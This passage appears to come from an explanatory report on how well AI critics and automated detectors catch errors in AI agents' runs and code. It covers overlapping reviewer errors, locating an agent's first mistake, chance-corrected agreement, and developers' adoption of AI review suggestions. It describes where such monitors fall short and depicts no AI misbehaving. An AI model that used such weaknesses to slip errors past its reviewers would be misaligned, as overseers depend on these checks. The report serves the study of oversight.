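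The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than people's did, in 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers but only 3% of comparisons between two people. A second AI critic may therefore add less than a second person would, and when three similar critics find no errors, that is weaker evidence that there are none than if the three were independent. This concern is stronger when a programmer asks an agent to check its own code. The AI reviewers also commonly lost track of material spread across long papers and several files, a weakness that would also matter in a long transcript.

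### Locating the mistake in an agent's run

Rahman and colleagues, whose classification of agents' mistakes appears earlier, also tested whether six leading AI models of the time could find the first mistake in a run, using 1,423 of their runs in which people had marked that step. The best model chose the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models often came close, however. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of the failed software runs.

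Even a rough pointer could help. In the earlier model of reading time, a reviewer with 30 minutes for a 300-step run had a 21% chance of catching its one wrong step. Suppose a tool names a step within three of the error 49% of the time, and the reviewer first reads that step and the three on either side. Reading those seven steps takes just over two minutes and gives a 34% chance of catching the error. Spending the rest of the 30 minutes on other steps raises the chance to about 44%. The real gain would be smaller, because the failed software runs averaged only 28 steps and the models did worse on longer runs.

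The models did better on the biology runs, where the best model found the exact step 63.2% of the time. These runs were much shorter, and the people marking them could see suggestions from AI models. They had instructions to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may still have drawn their answers closer to the models'.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, to label every step in a run as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model could do well on many measures by never objecting. To prevent this, they based the reward for failed runs mainly on

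share of correct steps left alone × share of wrong steps caught

A model that calls every step correct scores 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the two shares instead would have given it 0.5, even though it catches no errors.

They scored Scout against human labels on 258 software and terminal runs that weren't in its training data, and report that it located the first mistake in a run better than much larger models. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On software tasks, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

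Choosing the best attempt is easier than explaining an error to a person, because the model only has to rank a good run above a bad one. Rahman and colleagues didn't test Scout with human reviewers, so the study doesn't show whether its labels would help people catch more errors or lead them to skip the steps Scout marked as correct.

### When high agreement means little

Companies choosing an automatic detector usually want to know how often it agrees with people. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, show how misleading that figure can be. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. A simple program then labelled whether the agent had re-checked a calculation in each run by looking for the same calculation appearing twice.

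The program agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

| | Reviewer: re-checked | Reviewer: not re-checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: re-checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Program: not re-checked | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The reviewer found a re-check in only six runs. If the program had assigned its 16 "re-checked" labels at random, it would still have agreed with the reviewer about 76% of the time, mostly because both would usually have said no. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the program closed:

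kappa = (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29

A program that never reported a re-check would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of 81 runs (93%), but its kappa would be zero. The audited program reported a re-check 16 times and was right only 4 times. It counted repetition as checking, for instance when an agent got stuck in a loop. It also missed two runs in which the agent explained why the calculator was wrong but didn't use it again.

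The human labels were uncertain too. The reviewer could see the program's labels and, for many runs, confirmed them all in one step, which probably raised agreement. Two other people labelled 40 runs without seeing any labels, and the kappa between them was also only 0.29. Part of the problem may therefore be that people disagree about what counts as a re-check.

When a label is common, a model can get a high F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) without distinguishing between cases. Rahman and colleagues report that the best model had an F1 of 88% at distinguishing failed terminal runs from successful ones. But 75% of those runs had failed, so a model that labeled every run a failure would have scored 86%.

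The software runs were more evenly balanced, and the published figures can be converted into hits and false alarms.

| Model | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the failed ones. If only 5 runs in 100 had failed, GPT-5.5 would flag about 4 of the failed runs and 52 correct ones. A reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong in the flagged runs would soon have good reason to ignore the flags.

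### Which suggestions developers adopt

AI critics already review a lot of code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to the suggested version and remained in the merged code.

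Developers adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from people. They had to sort through more than three times as many AI suggestions to get about the same number of adopted changes.

A low adoption rate doesn't mean that the unadopted suggestions were wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted.

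| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer claimed to have fixed it, but no matching change was found | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another approach | 10.2% |
| Postponed or unclear | 9.5% |

When a developer fixes the problem another way, the critic has probably found a real error, yet the suggestion counts as a failure. If these shares held for all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of all AI suggestions would have been rejected as incorrect, far fewer than the 83% that developers didn't adopt. But the sample covers only suggestions that received a reply, and about 86% of AI-started reviews ended without one. Developers may have ignored those suggestions because they were wrong or trivial, or may never have read them.

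Adoption can also overstate how often suggestions are correct, since a developer may accept a plausible but mistaken change. Adopted AI suggestions tended to make the code slightly longer and more complex, whereas those from people slightly reduced its complexity. The added length and complexity could make later reviews harder, though they aren't evidence of errors.

Presentation may have affected adoption too. AI reviewers' comments were harder to read, scoring about 43 on a reading-ease scale, compared with 67 to 73 for people's comments. AI reviewers also usually stated a weakness and a fix together, while people more often asked questions. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the advice's quality, developers' greater willingness to listen to a colleague, or people's knowledge of the projects. The adoption rates also exclude errors that no reviewer noticed,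 because those errors produced no suggestions.
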